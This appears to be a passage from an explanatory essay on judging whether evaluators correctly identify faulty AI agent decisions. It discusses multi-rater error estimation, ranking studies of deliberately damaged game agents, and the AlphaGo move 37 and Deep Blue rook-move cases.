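There is a rough equivalent with language models as evaluators. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o a shortlist of suspicious steps before asking it to find the decisive step in runs from Who&When. They built one shortlist from expert rules about how agents go wrong, such as repeating a command or exceeding their authority. On 54 long runs, GPT-4o was right 27.8% of the time with this shortlist and 14.8% with a random one. When it made its own shortlist by reading the steps in order, it was right 25.9% of the time, one run fewer than with the expert rules. On the shorter runs, all three shortlists gave almost the same result. A good shortlist clearly helped on long runs. There is little sign that the expert knowledge itself helped,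 although the rules added four correct answers with another model, DeepSeek-R1.

### Estimating the errors of several raters

When nobody knows which decisions are sound, it may still be possible to estimate evaluators' error rates from how they agree and disagree. Dawid and Skene proposed a method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), with doctors' assessments of patients as their example. For fault-finding, it would work like this:

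1. Several evaluators judge the same decisions separately.
2. A majority vote gives a provisional answer for each decision.
3. The program compares each evaluator with these answers to estimate that person's hit rate and false alarm rate.
4. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each decision is faulty, giving more weight to evaluators who seem more accurate.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

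Separating evaluators' errors from the agent's using only the evaluators' flags normally requires at least three evaluators. Three evaluators can flag a decision in eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are seven unknowns: three hit rates, three false alarm rates and the share of decisions that are faulty. With two evaluators there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers.

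The simple version of the method assumes that evaluators make their mistakes independently. Suppose 10% of decisions are faulty, and three evaluators each have the error rates from the earlier example, flagging 90% of faulty decisions and 21 of every 90 sound ones. If all three flag a decision and their errors are independent, it has about an 86% chance of being faulty. If they all learned the same wrong rule about refunds and always make the same mistakes, three flags are no more evidence than one, and the chance is 30%.

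The method also assumes that each decision has one right answer. If some evaluators think every refund needs an apology and others don't, the program may rate the minority as inaccurate when they are applying a different standard. Adding more evaluators who share the majority's standard would only make the program more confident in that judgment. Even a few known faults and clean controls would help reveal mistakes that the evaluators share.

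### Ranking damaged agents

Researchers can also alter an agent and test whether people notice that it has become worse, which avoids asking about individual decisions. In their 2022 ranking study, Dodge and colleagues took a neural network that played a version of noughts and crosses in which four in a row wins. They added random noise to the weights in one layer at a time, producing 24 altered agents. Ten people then ranked the original agent and five of the altered ones, and the researchers compared these rankings with the results of a large tournament.

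Two people ranked all six agents correctly. Of the 31 wrong placements, 23 were off by only one place. Seven people correctly placed the best agent and seven the worst, but the agents in third and fourth place were much harder to tell apart. The third-placed agent won only 526 of their 1,000 games against each other, so the two were almost equal, and confusing them is a smaller mistake than it looks.

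The right order can also depend on the opponent. The fourth-placed agent won more tournament games than the fifth, but the fifth did better against an opponent that moved at random, winning 81.4% of its games compared with 73.0% for the fourth. Someone who ranked the fifth-placed agent above the fourth could be right about how well they play against weak opponents, so even a numerical answer key depends on a choice about what counts as good.

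This method assumes that random damage resembles the faults of real agents. Noise in a network may make an agent worse at everything, while the refund agent fails only when an old policy is in the files. Participants also watched the agents play whole games, so they could rank them partly by who won, without understanding why. Someone who ranks the agents well may therefore still be unable to find the fault in any of them.

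Rerunning the agent from the flagged step, with that step corrected, tests a particular diagnosis more directly, provided that someone can restore the original state. But if the correction makes no difference, that is only weak evidence of a false alarm, because the run may already have been beyond recovery or may contain a second fault.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Move 37 of the second game was so unusual that one commentator initially thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and people now often cite the move as an example of machine creativity. The Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues* describes several moves in that game that many commentators suspected were errors but that later gave AlphaGo an advantage.

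There is good evidence that experts doubted the move. The usual evidence that it was a strong move is weaker, because it is mostly AlphaGo's victory and the experts' later admiration. A win doesn't show that every move was good, and outcome bias could have made the move look better afterwards. An AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto that it is generally hard in Go to tell which moves are decisive. AlphaGo also won the fifth game, yet Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) left open whether an early move in that game was a mistake or a creative new idea.

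A statistical model of several raters could easily have misjudged move 37. Professional players learn many of the same patterns, so their doubts were not independent, and the model might have treated their agreement as strong evidence of a mistake. Clean controls would have shown how often professionals object to good but unusual moves, but a player stronger than the professionals would first have had to identify which unusual moves were good.

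Replay could compare move 37 with a more conventional move by playing many games from each resulting position. But if AlphaGo played both sides, the comparison would be reliable only if it played the later positions well. In the fourth game, according to the University of Toronto interview, AlphaGo gave Lee's move 78 about a one-in-ten-thousand chance. If it had played both sides from the position before that move, it might almost never have tried the move that beat it. A stronger program would give a more reliable comparison, but it would still have to play enough games from each position to detect a small difference.

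AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was also misleading after Lee's move. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79. The estimate was still about 70% then, and fell sharply only at move 87. An evaluator who trusted the 70% would have missed the mistake, and one who looked for sudden drops in the estimate, as the developers of the StarCraft agent did, would have started eight moves too late.

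### Deep Blue's rook move

The opposite story comes from 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. On its 44th move in the first game, Deep Blue moved a rook to a square that made no sense, and it lost the game one move later. In the popular version, a software bug caused the move, but Kasparov took it as a sign of deep thought and lost confidence.

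There is good evidence for the bug. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum post by BB+ quotes the book *Behind Deep Blue* by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the computer's designers. Hsu wrote that Deep Blue had selected a different rook move, which would have prolonged the game, and that a colleague fixed the bug that night. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* attributes a slightly different account to one of the designers, in which the bug prevented Deep Blue from choosing any of the moves it had analysed, so it played one at random. In both accounts the move was a malfunction, but they differ on what went wrong.

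Kasparov's reaction is less certain. Boyd, of the University of Houston, attributes the claim that Kasparov saw "superior intelligence" in the move to the writer Nate Silver, and adds that nobody will ever fully know how the move affected Kasparov's play. Some retellings also confuse two games. The moves that made Kasparov suspect cheating came in the second game, after Hsu's colleague had fixed the bug, but TIME suggests that a bug may have produced the move that made him suspicious.

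Kasparov read human qualities into Deep Blue. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes him as writing that it showed "a very human sense of danger". He also resigned the second game after missing a mistake by Deep Blue that would have let him draw. Friends told him about the draw the next morning. He may have resigned because he trusted the computer too much, or he may simply have been tired or have overlooked the drawing line.

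The rook move shows a limit of replay. Hsu's account implies that Deep Blue was losing anyway, so replacing the move with the intended one would probably not have changed the result. Replay would have given the correction a score near zero, even though the bug could have ruined a better position. The program's internal record was much more useful, because it could show whether the move played was the one the search had selected.

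Researchers could test whether the computer's reputation affected the judgment by showing the same rook move to several grandmasters and telling some of them that a club player made it. If only those who believed it was Deep Blue's move found a deep purpose in it, the error would come from the evaluators' expectations. The same test would work for move 37, with some players told that a beginner made it.

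### Can an evaluator be wrong about their own standards?

All these methods assume that an evaluator can be wrong. But Khanna and colleagues define failure by each user's own standards. A critic could object that, under this definition, a report is true simply because the user makes it. The false alarms would then be disagreements with the researchers.

The objection does not apply to faults in the agent's reasoning. A prediction that breaks the rules of the game is wrong whatever the user wants from the agent. Khanna and colleagues scored people against objective mistakes like this, so they could count errors without contradicting their definition of a failure.

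People can also be wrong about whether a decision meets their own standard. Suppose a manager wants every refund to follow the current policy and flags a $50 payment because they think the policy allows $80. The manager would withdraw the report after seeing the current policy. Their standard hasn't changed, so the report was a mistake by that standard. Participants in the StarCraft experiment made similar corrections when they marked a suspected problem and later labelled it "no problem".

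Evaluators could therefore write down their expectations first, as in the after-action review. After they report a failure, a facilitator could show them any facts they missed and ask whether they still object. The facilitator would have to do the same for some decisions the evaluators accepted, or the procedure would remove false alarms without revealing missed failures. Evaluators might also defer to a confident facilitator, so showing them the policy itself would be better than telling them they are wrong.

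Some objections will remain after any misunderstanding is cleared up. A manager who fully understands the policy, the agent and the result may still think that a refund without an apology is a failure, while a colleague thinks it is fine. More training in AI or a replay of the run would not resolve that disagreement. The shop has to decide whether it wants the apology before an engineer can treat its absence as something to fix.
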